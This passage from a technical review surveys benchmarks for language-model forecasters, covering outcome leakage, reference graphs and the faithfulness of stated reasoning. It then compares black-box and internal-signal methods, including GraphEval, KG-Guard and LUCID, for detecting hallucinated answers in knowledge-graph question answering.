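| Car maker runs out of cells, 10 April | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | Absent | No |

Recall is 2/5, or 40%. If the model had expected the salt to run out on 25 March, recall would be 60%. Three of the key events happened after 10 March, so a model that listed only known facts could not score above 40%.

### Results in six settings

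Chi and colleagues tested six models on 120 of the questions. They excluded a question for any model whose training data might have covered it, which left 525 model-question pairs. The Brier scores in the table are averages of the six models' scores, weighted by each model's number of questions.

| Setting | Accuracy | Brier score | Source precision | Key-event recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 58.7% | 0.24 | – | – |
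| Causal graph imagined without search | 56.6% | 0.25 | – | 4.9% |
| Search | 68.8% | 0.20 | 62.9% | – |
| Search and graph | 64.4% | 0.22 | 58.5% | 9.8% |
| Search and graph, one day before resolution | 74.7% | 0.19 | 68.4% | 14.4% |
| Live web, with no date limit | 88.8% | 0.10 | – | 10.5% |

Search helped most, and without it the models' probabilities were hardly better than always saying 50%. Adding a causal graph to search lowered the accuracy of all six models, by 1.0 to 9.1 points. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell the most, but its Brier score barely changed (0.181 to 0.182), which suggests many of the flipped answers were close to 50%.

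Chi and colleagues conclude that drawing a graph helps models recover key events, but they didn't test this directly, because models that only searched produced no graph to score. Graphs drawn with search contained twice as many key events as graphs imagined without it, but the models that drew them answered no better than models that only searched.

When models searched and drew a graph, source precision was 62.6% for correct forecasts and 48.0% for incorrect ones. Key-event recall was 10.8% for correct forecasts and 8.0% for incorrect ones, a difference of about one seventh of an event per question. With search alone, the gap in source precision was 2.2 points (63.7% and 61.5%). In the search-and-graph setting, DeepSeek V4 Flash's incorrect forecasts had slightly higher source precision than its correct ones. Good sources may improve forecasts, but well-reported events may also be easier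 to research and to predict.

The models still answered a quarter of the questions wrongly a day before the outcome, when nearly all the evidence was available. Chi and colleagues suspect that the models go wrong mainly in the last step, when they turn evidence into a probability. A day before the outcome, GPT-4o found almost as many of the key events as Gemini 3 Pro (12.6% and 13.3%) but answered 66.9% of its questions correctly, compared with 79.6% for Gemini. This fits their explanation, but both models found so few key events that the rest of their evidence may have differed a lot.

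### Remembered and leaked answers

Without tools, GPT-5.4 answered 69.2% of all 120 questions correctly, but 65 of them had opened before its training data ended in August 2025. Its accuracy on the other 55 was 52.7%, which implies about 83% on the earlier 65. Excluding 52 questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro lowered its accuracy from 65.0% to 54.4%, while excluding 12 for each of the two Gemini models lowered theirs by less than two points.

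The 16.5-point fall does not measure how many answers GPT-5.4 remembered, because the filter removes any question that opened before the training data ended, even if the outcome came later. Most of the benchmark's questions resolved between December 2025 and February 2026, so GPT-5.4 probably never saw the outcomes of many of the removed questions. It may have known more of the background to these questions, or they may have been easier.

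Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that such a fall can occur even when models haven't memorized the answers. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's training data ended, so none could have remembered the answers. Four still did significantly better on the older of these questions. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores and outcomes alone can't distinguish memory from fresher knowledge, however many questions there are.

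To separate memory from legitimate knowledge, the researchers looked for a sudden jump in performance at the training cut-off, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. They found a jump of 0.078 in Brier score for GPT-5.5, but no significant jump for GPT-5.4. The 95% interval for GPT-5.4 runs from −0.015 to 0.158, so memory could still have helped it a good deal.

Even a partial memory of the outcome can improve a score greatly. Suppose a model would give the car maker's cut a 40% chance without it, and a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to the right answer, to 70%. The Brier score then falls by three quarters, from 0.36 to 0.09. The 70% forecast also looks like the result of careful reasoning.

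Search can leak outcomes too, even with a date filter. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) saved search results while questions were open. After the outcomes were known, they repeated the searches on three services, asking only for pages published before the forecast date. Depending on the service, the new results effectively revealed the outcome for 43% to 92% of questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier score of 0.080 with the service that leaked most, compared with 0.224 on the saved results. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) traces such leaks to edited articles, links to newer stories and wrong dates, among other causes.

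WorldReasoner uses stored articles instead of live search, but an article edited between its timestamp and its collection could still reveal the outcome.

The choice of question can also reveal the answer. Suppose someone writes "Will the car maker cut output before 30 April?" only because they read in May that it had. If a model is told or can infer that the question is about the past, "yes" is a safe guess. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed.

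### Weaknesses of the reference graphs

Low key-event recall is hard to interpret. Models with live web access answered 88.8% of questions correctly, presumably often because they could look up the outcome, but their graphs contained only 10.5% of the key events. They probably knew what had happened but described it differently from the reference graph.

Strict word matching explains part of the low recall. "The cell maker runs out of lithium salt" and "Battery supplier exhausts its lithium stocks" describe the same event but share only one word, so they would probably not match. When Chi and colleagues compared meanings instead of words, recall in the setting with search and a graph rose from 9.8% to 14.2%, but the ranking of the settings stayed the same.

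The references are also unreliable. Human reviewers rejected many of the references' events but didn't check every causal link or impact score, even though the impact scores help determine the key events. One permitted type of causal link is "correlates", so a link labelled causal may record only a correlation.

The reference graphs, like the article scores in *PROPHET*, depend on the outcome, which could favour correct forecasts. If the invented car maker had kept running, its large stock of cells might have replaced the closure as a key event, and the same forecast would have scored worse on both reasoning and outcome.

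Chi and colleagues compared the reference graphs with betting prices as an outside check. For 75.3% of 81 questions, the events in the graph pushed in the same overall direction as the price. For individual events, the agreement was 59.7%. This is weaker support for the graphs than it seems, because prices move towards the outcome as it becomes clear, and the graph's builder already knew the outcome.

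Most differences between the models are too small to rank them. GPT-5.4's accuracy has a margin of error of about 13 points, because only 55 questions remained. With search and a graph, Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 3 Flash by 73.1% to 64.8%, a difference of nine questions out of 108. The 525 pairs also provide less information than 525 separate questions would, because the models answered many of the same questions.

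### Turning evidence into a probability

Later tests with newer models suggest that the last step is only part of the problem. ForecastGym gave four models the same saved evidence for 144 questions from September 2026. Their forecasts shortly before the events had Brier scores of 0.217 to 0.244, compared with 0.176 for betting prices (lower is better). Without evidence, every model scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

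On average, the four models' forecasts were as well calibrated as the betting prices, but they were much worse than the prices at giving higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't. Suppose 30% of port closures lead to production cuts. A model that gives every closure a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help the car maker work out whether this closure will lead to cuts.

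Tao and colleagues then looked at the cases in which models' forecasts were least accurate relative to the betting price. Missing public information accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as misread evidence. This ratio is rough because Gemini 3.8 Flash diagnosed the errors knowing the outcomes.

Some of the misreadings were serious. One question required more than 225 ships to pass through the Panama Canal in a week. All four models read that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, so exactly 226 ships had to pass, but three of them put the chance between 43% and 60%, while the betting price implied 6%.

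*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight models with search on 287 questions dated 1 July 2026. Search improved the Brier score of all eight. GPT-6 Astra's fell from about 0.21 to 0.17, and Claude Opus 5.5's from about 0.20 to 0.18. Models with similar accuracy could still differ in calibration. The average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies was 0.110 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.058 for GPT-6 Astra.

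On 54 questions with a betting price, the best three models did slightly better than the price. This result is more favourable than ForecastGym's, but it comes from few questions. The models' research records also contain errors of judgement. In one case, several models trusted a specific but unofficial report over a newer official statement. In another, models applied one coin's production timeline to a different coin.

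*CHAIN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a causal graph, which neither of the newer tests asks models to draw, and it uses a formula for part of the last step. A program finds causal paths for and against an event, gives each a strength between 0 and 1, and removes paths that share too many links with a stronger one. It combines the strengths a and b of two paths on the same side as 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

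Suppose two paths in the port example support a cut, with strengths of 0.5 and 0.4, and one path with a strength of 0.2 opposes it. The combined supporting strength, S, is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, and the opposing strength, O, is 0.2. The odds of a cut are (1 + S)/(1 − S) divided by (1 + O)/(1 − O), or about 3.8 to 1, which is a probability of 79%. The system then averages this probability with the language model's own estimate, giving the formula more weight when the paths are numerous, strong and balanced. If the formula has a weight of 0.3 and the model's estimate is 60%, the final forecast is 66%.

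Across four question sets, this method improved the average Brier scores of three older models from 0.24–0.27 to 0.18–0.19 and raised their accuracy from 59–63% to 72–76%. The gains were smaller on four other sets. Ordinary graph retrieval often made forecasts worse. With GPT-4o-mini, all four graph retrieval systems had worse Brier scores than the model alone.

CHAIN is the best evidence here that a causal graph can improve a forecast, but the formula may not account for most of the improvement. The language model's own estimate also draws on the graph, including past outcomes. When Liu and colleagues removed any one of the method's three main parts, DeepSeek-V3's average accuracy was still between 71% and 74%, compared with 76% for the full method and 63% for the model alone.

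### An auditor's table

An auditor can use the three scores together to decide what to check next. The auditor should judge whether a score is good or poor by comparing it with the system's usual scores on similar questions, since even the best settings have low key-event recall.

| Outcome | Evidence | Reasoning | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Good | Good | The model reasoned from its evidence, though it may also have remembered the outcome. | Remove the most important article and ask again. |
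| Right | Good | Poor | The model guessed, or described the key events in other words. | Compare the events by hand. |
| Right | Poor | Good | The model knew the story from training, or cited other reports of the same events. | Check the training cut-off, then the cited articles. |
| Right | Poor | Poor | Memory or luck. | Ask again without evidence, and try newer questions. |
| Wrong | Good | Good | The outcome was unlikely, or the model weighed the evidence badly. | Check calibration over many forecasts. |
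| Wrong | Good | Poor | The model missed the important facts in its sources. | Give it those facts alone and ask again. |
| Wrong | Poor | Good | The model built a plausible story and then drew the wrong conclusion, or cited unlisted sources. | Look for support for each event. |
| Wrong | Poor | Poor | The search failed. | Supply better articles and ask again. |

A single forecast can fall in any row by chance, so the auditor should look at which rows contain the most forecasts over many questions. A system whose right answers mostly rest on poor evidence and poor reasoning is likely to do worse on new events.

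### Whether the stated reasons mattered

None of WorldReasoner's scores compares the explanation with the probability. A model could cite the right articles, describe every step from the closure to the cut, and then give the cut a 10% chance. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) has a language model judge whether the reasoning matches the forecast, along with four other qualities. On 170 forecasts, the judge's average scores were within half a point of human raters' on a scale that goes up to 4.

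An explanation can match the forecast and still leave out what influenced it. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) removed one article at a time from the input of a small model trained for forecasting. Removing an article changed the stated probability by more than five percentage points in 460 cases. In 107 of these (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it normally does between attempts. Each probability was an average of only three attempts, so some of the shifts may have been due to chance.

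The model disclosed its use of false evidence more often. When the researchers added a misleading article, the model accepted and cited it on 81.2% of questions. An auditor could trace the error to the article, but the model still usually failed to reject plausible false evidence.

A model may also choose its answer before it writes out its reasoning. On 67% of the test questions, a larger model from the same family gave the same answer when made to respond immediately as when it could reason first. Reasoning first raised its accuracy by only 1.9 points.

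*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) measures how much a forecast depends on evidence from after the forecast date. The method splits the forecast's explanation into single claims and has the model forecast again with different combinations of them, which shows how much each claim moves the probability. Suppose the port closure moves the invented forecast by 20 points, the supply contract by 10, and a line stoppage on 20 March by 30. The stoppage, which happened after the forecast date, is one of three claims but accounts for half of the total influence (30/60).

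With date-filtered search, later information accounted for 17–19% of the influence on questions that resolved after the models' training data ended. That information must have come mainly from the retrieved pages, since the models could not have learned it in training. Checking each claim's date and replacing the late ones reduced the share to 3–4%.

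## Detecting wrong answers without access to the model's internals

An auditor can check a few dozen answers by hand, but a system may give thousands a day, so a program is needed to pick out the ones most likely to be wrong. Because many developers use a language model through a paid service that returns only text, the program has to work from the question, the retrieved graph and the answer. It can look up each claim, compare meanings, ask another model to judge the answer, repeat the question, or apply a detector trained on past errors.

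### Looking up a claim and comparing meanings

The check that takes the least compute turns a claim into a triple and looks it up in the graph. On the invented port graph, "The cell maker supplies the car maker" passes, but "The cell maker delivers batteries to the car maker" fails, although it means much the same, because the graph has no relation named "delivers batteries to".

A looser check only tests whether a path connects the two entities. This catches invented names and pairs of unrelated entities, but it doesn't test whether connected entities have the relation that the answer states. "The port owns the car maker" passes because a path runs from the port through the salt and the cell maker to the car maker.

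A program can also check the relation by comparing embeddings of the claim and the triples, which are lists of numbers that are similar when texts have similar meanings. It would probably accept "delivers batteries to", but it might also accept "buys from", because buying and supplying are closely related, and so miss a reversed link. A language model that reads the whole path can make finer distinctions, including negations and claims that depend on several links, but it takes more computation and also makes mistakes.

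An answer can meet one of a question's conditions and still be wrong. *Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about a business conference sponsored by the company PLS Inc. The retrieved triples listed MarketMakers as sponsored by PLS Inc and as a business conference, but the model chose Dealmakers Expo because it "sounds like a business-focused event". PLS Inc does sponsor Dealmakers Expo, so a program that checks only the sponsorship would accept the answer. The program also has to check that the event is a business conference.

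### Splitting an answer into claims

A longer answer can mix true and false claims. Sansford, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *GraphEval*, check the claims one at a time:

1. A language model converts the answer into triples.
2. A smaller model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, compares each triple with the source text and estimates the probability that the triple is inconsistent with it.
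3. If that probability is above 0.5 for any triple, the whole answer counts as hallucinated, and the program lists the triples responsible.

Despite its name, GraphEval doesn't need a knowledge graph as its source. The triples come from the answer, and the source is ordinary text.

Sansford and colleagues tested whether splitting summaries of news articles into triples helped three small models detect faulty summaries, using summaries that people had labelled. Splitting raised the models' balanced accuracy by an average of 6.2 points. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty summaries caught and the share of sound summaries passed, so guessing scores 50%. The gains were 4.3 to 11.1 points on summaries averaging 63 words, but scores hardly changed on summaries averaging 18 words, presumably because there was little to split.

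A checker that rejects an answer whenever it flags a single triple will raise more false alarms as answers get longer. If it wrongly flags 5% of sound triples, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject about 40% of sound answers that contain ten triples (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Extracting triples can also change a claim's meaning. "The car maker may cut output if the port stays closed" could become (car maker, will cut, output), which drops the condition.

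Sansford and colleagues also had a model rewrite the flagged triples and put the corrections back into the summaries. Between 54% and 70% of the flagged summaries then passed, but the researchers graded them with the same detector that had flagged them. They call these "believed" corrections and recommend that people check them.

### Later versions of claim-level checking

Later methods have not clearly improved on GraphEval. In *Graphing the Truth*, Agrawal (2025) extracted triples from both the source and the answer, then tested each answer triple against only the closest source triples. Balanced accuracy on the same 63-word summaries was 53.0%, barely better than guessing, compared with 71.5% for GraphEval. Agrawal suspects that the program counted every failed extraction as a hallucination. Developers should record such failures separately, as unchecked claims.

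A much simpler method that used no triples did almost as well as GraphEval. It tested each sentence together with the sentences before and after it, and scored 70.0%. A version that tested each sentence alone took about 30 minutes, while the method with two sets of triples took about eight hours. Triples still help show which part of a sentence is wrong, but they may add little to the accuracy of the verdict.

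*KEA Explain* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) compares whole graphs. It builds one graph from the answer and another from the source text or Wikidata, and gives similar labels a common name. It then measures how much the two graphs' structures overlap, and flags the answer if the overlap is too small. It can also suggest a correction, such as replacing a link to Rome with one to Paris if the answer names Rome as the capital of France.

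With Wikidata as the source, the program caught 98.4% of the inaccurate sentences in a set of passages written by GPT-3, and 73.4% of the sentences it flagged were inaccurate. But 73.0% of all the sentences were inaccurate, so flagging every sentence would have given an F1 of 84.4, slightly above the program's 84.1. By these figures, the program flagged more than nine in ten of the accurate sentences. Haskins and Adams attribute the false alarms to specialised entities that the program could not find in Wikidata. They had also set the threshold to maximise F1, which favours flagging nearly everything when most sentences are wrong.

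Other successors combine graphs with a language model. According to Sawczyn and colleagues, GraphCheck (2025) builds graphs from both the claim and the source, then feeds information from them to a model that gives the verdict.

### Asking a second model or asking again

A developer can skip the extraction and have another model judge the answer, given the question and the graph. The judge needs precise instructions, since Valjakka and colleagues found that its verdicts depend heavily on whether it is asked if an answer is supported or if it is true. A judge may also share the answering model's factual errors.

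Repeated sampling needs no judge. In Sawczyn and colleagues' adaptation of SelfCheckGPT, an earlier detector, the system answers the same question five or ten times. An answer's risk score is the share of attempts that leave it out. If the system names the right port in three of ten attempts, that answer scores 0.7. For long texts, researchers can split each attempt into separate facts before comparing them, according to *Zero-Resource Hallucination Detection for Text Generation via Graph-Based Contextual Knowledge Triples Modeling*.

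Sampling measures consistency, so it misses any error the model repeats every time. Dolci, Jovanovik and Hose (2026) point out in *Towards LLM-KG Symbiosis for Reducing Factual Hallucinations* that it also fails when a model is unsure of something true. Questions with several right answers are a problem for sampling, as they are for voting, because a correct answer may be missing from most attempts.

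Zhu and colleagues compared the two approaches on answers from three graph-based systems, including Think-on-Graph. People labelled the answers and found that 29.65% on average contained a statement inconsistent with the facts or the retrieved triples. The judge was right about 69% to 77% of answers, depending on the question set. At the average error rate, approving every answer would be right about 70% of the time.

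Sampling ranked answers by risk better than the judge did. Given one faulty and one sound answer, a sampling method gave the faulty one the higher risk score 70% to 75% of the time, compared with 63% to 68% for the judge and 50% for guessing. Zhu and colleagues' own detector uses the answering model's attention, so it needs access to the model's internals.

### How KG-Guard scores an answer

KG-Guard, the detector built by Sawczyn and colleagues, learns from examples of a system's right and wrong answers. It gives every node that the system returns a probability of being wrong. Suppose someone asks about the invented graph, "Which company supplies the car maker?", and the system returns the port. KG-Guard works as follows:

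1. A text encoder turns each node's name into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning. It does the same for the relations and the question.
2. KG-Guard adds 20 numbers to each node to mark whether the question mentions it, and another 20 to mark whether the system returned it as an answer. Here the car maker gets the first mark and the port gets the second.
3. It adds a new node for the question and links it, in both directions, to the nodes that the question mentions. In this case that is only the car maker.
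4. Each node updates its numbers using those of its neighbours and the relations that link them, with more weight on some neighbours than others. It does this twice, so information can travel two hops.
5. A small neural network combines the port's updated numbers with those of the question and calculates the probability that the port is a wrong answer. KG-Guard flags the port if the probability is above a threshold.

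KG-Guard learns the marks, the weights and the final network from labelled examples, while the text encoder stays fixed.

The port is three hops from the car maker, so after two updates no information about the car maker has reached it. KG-Guard therefore classifies the answer from the port's name, its surroundings in the graph and the wording of the question, without checking the path from the question to the answer. It has learned what wrong answers usually look like, which can work well but doesn't establish that any particular answer follows from the graph.

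The graph does improve detection, though. A version given only the question had an F1 6.0 points lower on average. Removing the marks and the question node but keeping the rest of the graph lowered F1 by 2.2 points. Adding the model's own summary of its reasoning to the question-only version didn't help, and KG-Guard itself doesn't use the explanation.

### How well it works

Llama 4 Scout, the answering model, was often wrong even when its answers were restricted to retrieved nodes. Wrong answers made up 46% of all entries, including abstentions, on WebQSP, 55% on Complex WebQuestions and 63% on PUGG, a Polish question set based on Wikidata. When the model named a node, it was wrong 49%, 72% and 72% of the time, respectively.

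The table gives F1 scores for detecting wrong answers. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that were wrong with the share of wrong answers that the method flagged.

| Method | WebQSP | Complex WebQuestions | PUGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| KG-Guard | 82.0 | 87.4 | 84.3 |
| Text model trained on the same labels | 63.7 | 87.7 | 76.7 |
| Repeated sampling, ten attempts | 61.2 | 84.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge, with the model's reasoning | 59.2 | 84.2 | 81.2 |
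| Llama 4 Scout as judge, with the model's reasoning | 41.0 | 61.2 | 60.8 |
| Flagging every answer | 65.9 | 83.5 | 83.5 |

On WebQSP, KG-Guard was the only method in the table to beat a program that flags everything (last row). On the other two sets, that program came within four points of KG-Guard, so the high scores there are less impressive than they look.

Sampling did especially badly on WebQSP. One likely reason is that its questions have about ten correct answers each and the model returned about three, so correct answers could easily vary between attempts.

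F1 also doesn't show how widely false alarm rates vary. The reported recall and accuracy imply that KG-Guard flagged about 10% of the correct answers on WebQSP, a third on Complex WebQuestions and nearly 60% on PUGG. On PUGG, GPT-5-mini was almost as accurate as KG-Guard when it judged from the graph alone (78.2% compared with 78.8%). It flagged only about 7% of the correct answers but missed 28% of the wrong ones, while KG-Guard missed 6.5%. Which is better depends on whether accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a correct one does more harm. A developer can raise KG-Guard's threshold to reduce false alarms, and its probabilities are accurate enough to make this practical, with an average error of 2 to 8 points.

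KG-Guard also takes little compute to run. It has about 358 million parameters, most of them in the text encoder, compared with 109 billion for Llama 4 Scout. It checks an answer without calling a language model, while repeated sampling requires ten calls.

### The need to retrain

KG-Guard's main drawback is that it needs many labelled answers. Sawczyn and colleagues trained it on 5,467 to 33,206, depending on the question set. Because errors differ between models and retrieval methods, they trained a new detector for each combination. They did not test whether a detector trained on one system works on another.

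In one experiment, the researchers trained KG-Guard on correct and incorrect nodes from the answer keys instead of the system's actual answers. With the same number of examples, F1 hardly changed on WebQSP (81.4), but it fell to 81.7 on Complex WebQuestions and 71.3 on PUGG. Much of KG-Guard's performance on those two datasets evidently came from learning one system's mistakes, so it might not work as well on another system.

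The ranking of the methods can also change with the system. When G-Retriever, a system with a fine-tuned language model, answered the questions using the same subgraphs, the GPT-5-mini judge scored 85.9, 88.4 and 90.5, ahead of KG-Guard on every set. GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025, and a current frontier model would probably be a better judge. A developer should therefore compare a judge with a trained detector on a few hundred of their own system's answers before paying for thousands of labels.

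### What a KG-Guard flag means

KG-Guard's labels show whether an answer is in the answer key, not whether the retrieved facts support it. Suppose the invented graph lists two suppliers of the car maker and the key lists only one. A triple supports an answer naming the other supplier, but KG-Guard is trained to flag it. Dell'Oro checked answers marked wrong under the WebQSP key and found that such gaps are common.

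Failed retrieval affects the labels even more. At least one correct answer was among the retrieved nodes for 63% of questions on WebQSP, 40% on Complex WebQuestions and 48% on PUGG. On the remaining questions, the model could avoid a wrong answer only by abstaining, which it did 39% to 55% of the time. These questions account for most of the wrong answers on Complex WebQuestions and PUGG. A detector can therefore gain a lot by recognising questions on which retrieval tends to fail, but fixing the errors requires better retrieval.

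When a correct answer was among the retrieved nodes, 39% to 43% of the returned answers were still wrong. These errors are closer to what most people mean by a hallucination. An auditor who wants to detect unsupported answers specifically should have people label whether the retrieved triples support each answer, then train the detector on those labels.

### Sending flagged answers back

Sawczyn and colleagues also used the flags to correct answers. They gave the model the question, the subgraph, its previous answer and the names of the flagged nodes, and asked it to revise the answer. They repeated this until KG-Guard flagged nothing, or for at most five rounds.

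| Question set | Answer F1 before | Answer F1 after | Fully correct before | Fully correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 59.5 | 72.5 | 42.8% | 60.4% |
| Complex WebQuestions | 57.2 | 71.7 | 51.1% | 68.8% |
| PUGG | 53.1 | 67.2 | 45.3% | 62.3% |

Most of the gain came in the first round, so a developer could stop there. Many questions reached the five-round limit with an answer still flagged.

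The system had retrieved a correct answer for only 40% of the Complex WebQuestions questions, so the reported 69% can't be the share of all questions it answered fully correctly. The scores probably either exclude questions whose answer was never retrieved or give credit for abstaining on them. If they exclude those questions, the 14.5-point gain on Complex WebQuestions is about 6 points over all its questions. The researchers also did not compare KG-Guard with simply asking the model to try again, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on which nodes KG-Guard flags.

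Revision can't recover an answer that is missing from the subgraph. If KG-Guard flags every answer to a question, the system should search again or reply "unknown".

### Hypotheses that no graph can contain

All these checks become less useful when the right answer is new. Xiong, Xie and colleagues (2024) created this situation in *Improving Scientific Hypothesis Generation with Knowledge Grounded Large Language Models* by removing links from a biomedical graph and asking models to guess whether the relation between two entities was "stimulate", "inhibit" or "no relation". There were 100 questions of each type.

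By design, the graph contains none of the correct "stimulate" or "inhibit" answers, so a lookup would reject them along with the false ones. A "no relation" answer counts as correct only because the graph recorded no direct link between the two entities, and someone may yet discover one.

The KG-CoI system checks the reasoning behind a hypothesis instead of the hypothesis itself. It finds the entities in each step and retrieves any direct links between them, and GPT-4o-mini judges whether one of those links supports the step. The system's "confidence" in the hypothesis is the share of steps judged to be supported.

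In one case, Llama 3.1 8B was asked how carbon tetrachloride, a toxic solvent, affects the gene SLC17A5. It reasoned that the solvent causes liver injury and that the gene is associated with liver disease, then correctly answered "stimulate". The graph supports both steps, but neither shows whether the solvent stimulates or inhibits the gene. The steps would have received the same confidence if the model had answered "inhibit".

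The overall results also suggest that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. The table compares KG-CoI, which gives the model related links and research papers before it answers, with step-by-step reasoning that had no outside information.

| Model | Accuracy, reasoning alone | Accuracy, KG-CoI | Confidence, reasoning alone | Confidence, KG-CoI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 79.3% | 35.2% | 30.8% |
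| GPT-4o | 74.3% | 86.0% | 34.4% | 44.2% |

Llama's answers improved while its confidence fell. GPT-4o answered correctly 86% of the time, although the graph supported fewer than half of its steps. Some of the unsupported steps may have been true facts missing from the graph, and the checker, GPT-4o-mini, may have misjudged others. On 100 sample judgements, it agreed with one human annotator 74% of the time and with another 72% of the time, while the two annotators agreed with each other 90% of the time.

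A forecast raises the same difficulty, because its outcome isn't in the graph either. Dolci and colleagues propose a third label, "uncertain", for claims that the available sources neither support nor contradict. They would also exempt hypotheses from ordinary fact-checking. They have not yet built or tested their system, but the label is easy to adopt. It would keep a program from reporting a new idea as an error, or a gap in the graph as a hallucination.

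### Choosing a method

The costs in the table assume that the system has already retrieved its subgraph.

| Method | Access needed | Cost per answer | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up each triple | Graph and answer | Very low, plus extraction if the answer is prose | Missing or outdated facts, and true claims in other words |
| Check for a path | Graph and answer | Very low | Wrong relations between connected entities |
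| Compare embeddings | Graph or source text, and answer | Low | Relations that are similar but not equivalent, including reversed ones |
| Test each claim against the source, as in GraphEval | Source text and answer | One language model call, then a small model for each triple | Conditions lost in extraction, and errors in the source |
| Ask a model to judge | Question, graph and answer | One language model call | Errors that the judge also believes, and vague instructions |
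| Repeat the question | Permission to run the system again | Five to ten extra runs | Errors that recur every time, and questions with many right answers |
| Train a detector, as in KG-Guard | Question, graph, answer and thousands of labelled answers from the same system | Very low after training | Errors typical of other systems, mistakes in the answer key, and faulty explanations |
| Check the steps behind a hypothesis, as in KG-CoI | Graph and written reasoning | Up to one model call for each link checked | True steps that don't lead to the conclusion, and true steps missing from the graph |

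## Using the model's internal signals and confidence

A developer who runs an open model on their own machines can read its internal signals as it answers. Researchers have built detectors from two of these signals, attention scores and hidden states. Attention scores show how much the model draws on each earlier token when it writes the next one. Each of the model's layers has several attention heads, which calculate these scores in parallel. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer, and they change as the model combines information from other tokens. A developer without this access can still ask the model how confident it is, or estimate its confidence from several answers.

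### Attention to the path and alignment with the facts

Li and colleagues suspected that models make errors when they rely too much on the most direct path from the question to the answer and too little on the facts around it. They also suspected that the hidden states sometimes fail to represent the meaning of the retrieved facts. They defined a measure for each problem.

Path Reliance Degree (PRD) is the attention given to the shortest path minus the attention given to everything else:

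PRD = average of (a_path − a_rest)

Here a_path and a_rest are the shares of an answer token's attention that go to the path and to the rest, and the average covers all layers, heads and answer tokens. For the question "Which company supplies the car maker?" on the invented graph, the path is the single triple (cell maker, supplies, car maker). The two shares add up to 1, so a PRD of 0.7 means 85% of the attention went to the path.

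Semantic Alignment Score (SAS) measures how closely the answer resembles the retrieved facts inside the model:

SAS = average over answer tokens of the highest cos(h, g)

In this formula, h is the token's hidden state in a late layer and g is the average hidden state of one triple's text. The triples are those on the shortest path and some of their neighbours. The cosine is 1 when h and g point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

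Li and colleagues tested the measures on film questions that a single triple can answer. They split 5,000 answers from Llama 2 7B at the median of each measure. The table shows the share of wrong answers in each group.

| | Low path reliance | High path reliance |
|---|---|---|
| High alignment | 5.0% | 9.5% |
| Low alignment | 22.2% | 10.9% |

Poorly aligned answers were wrong more often at both levels of reliance. The effect of reliance is harder to explain, because high reliance went with more errors among well-aligned answers and fewer among poorly aligned ones. Li and colleagues suggest that scattered attention does more harm than focused attention when the model fails to absorb the facts. But the groups differed very little in attention. By the formula, the model gave the shortest path about 85% of its attention in the low-reliance groups and about 88% in the high-reliance groups. On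 a single-hop question, the shortest path is the fact that answers the question, so it is unclear why attending to it should cause errors.

The researchers then trained a detector on these measures and some surface features of the answer, such as its length, repeated words and punctuation. They evaluated it by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

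| Features | AUC, Llama 2 7B | AUC, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Path Reliance Degree | 0.550 | 0.507 |
| Semantic Alignment Score | 0.632 | 0.633 |
| Both measures | 0.657 | 0.673 |
| Both measures and surface features | 0.833 | 0.851 |

The surface features account for more than half of the detector's advantage over guessing. Li and colleagues did not test these features alone, so the internal measures may add little. The number of commas, for example, partly reflects how many names the model listed, and long lists may be harder to match with the answer key. On Llama 2, simply comparing the meanings of the question and answer gave an AUC of 0.691, higher than the two internal measures together, but on Qwen it did no better than guessing. The detector's high score is therefore weak evidence for the proposed mechanism.

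### Why a live system can't calculate these measures

The shortest path runs from the entities in the question to the correct answer, so a program can't find the path without the answer, which isn't known yet in live use. SAS has the same problem because the triples it uses come from that path and its surroundings.

Access to the correct answer may also have improved the test results. A correct answer repeats words from a triple on the path, and its hidden states will tend to resemble that triple's, so SAS may partly measure whether the model's answer matches the correct one. Li and colleagues also used the correct answer to choose the triples in the model's input, which guaranteed that the input contained the answer. Their test therefore excludes failed retrieval, a major source of errors in working systems.

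A developer could instead trace the path to whatever answer the model gives. If the model names the port as the car maker's supplier, that path has three triples instead of one, and strong attention to it might show that the model followed the wrong facts. The measures would then mean something different, so the developer would have to retrain and retest the detector.

Zhu and colleagues' attention-based detector, LUCID, doesn't need the correct answer once it is trained. It records the attention to each node and link separately for every layer and head, along with the similarity between each relation and the question. A small neural network combines this information across the graph to estimate the probability of a hallucination. The researchers trained LUCID on labelled answers from one graph-based system, then tested it without retraining on three systems and three other question sets.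 Its AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.81. Sawczyn and colleagues, by contrast, trained a separate KG-Guard for each system.

LUCID relied mostly on attention to detect hallucinations. When Zhu and colleagues replaced attention with scores from the hidden layers, the detector did hardly better than with random numbers. By contrast, Li and colleagues' hidden-state measure beat their attention measure, PRD, on both models. The results may conflict because the teams summarised the signals differently. PRD averages the attention from all layers and heads into one number. LUCID keeps the attention values separate, but its hidden-layer version averaged the scores.

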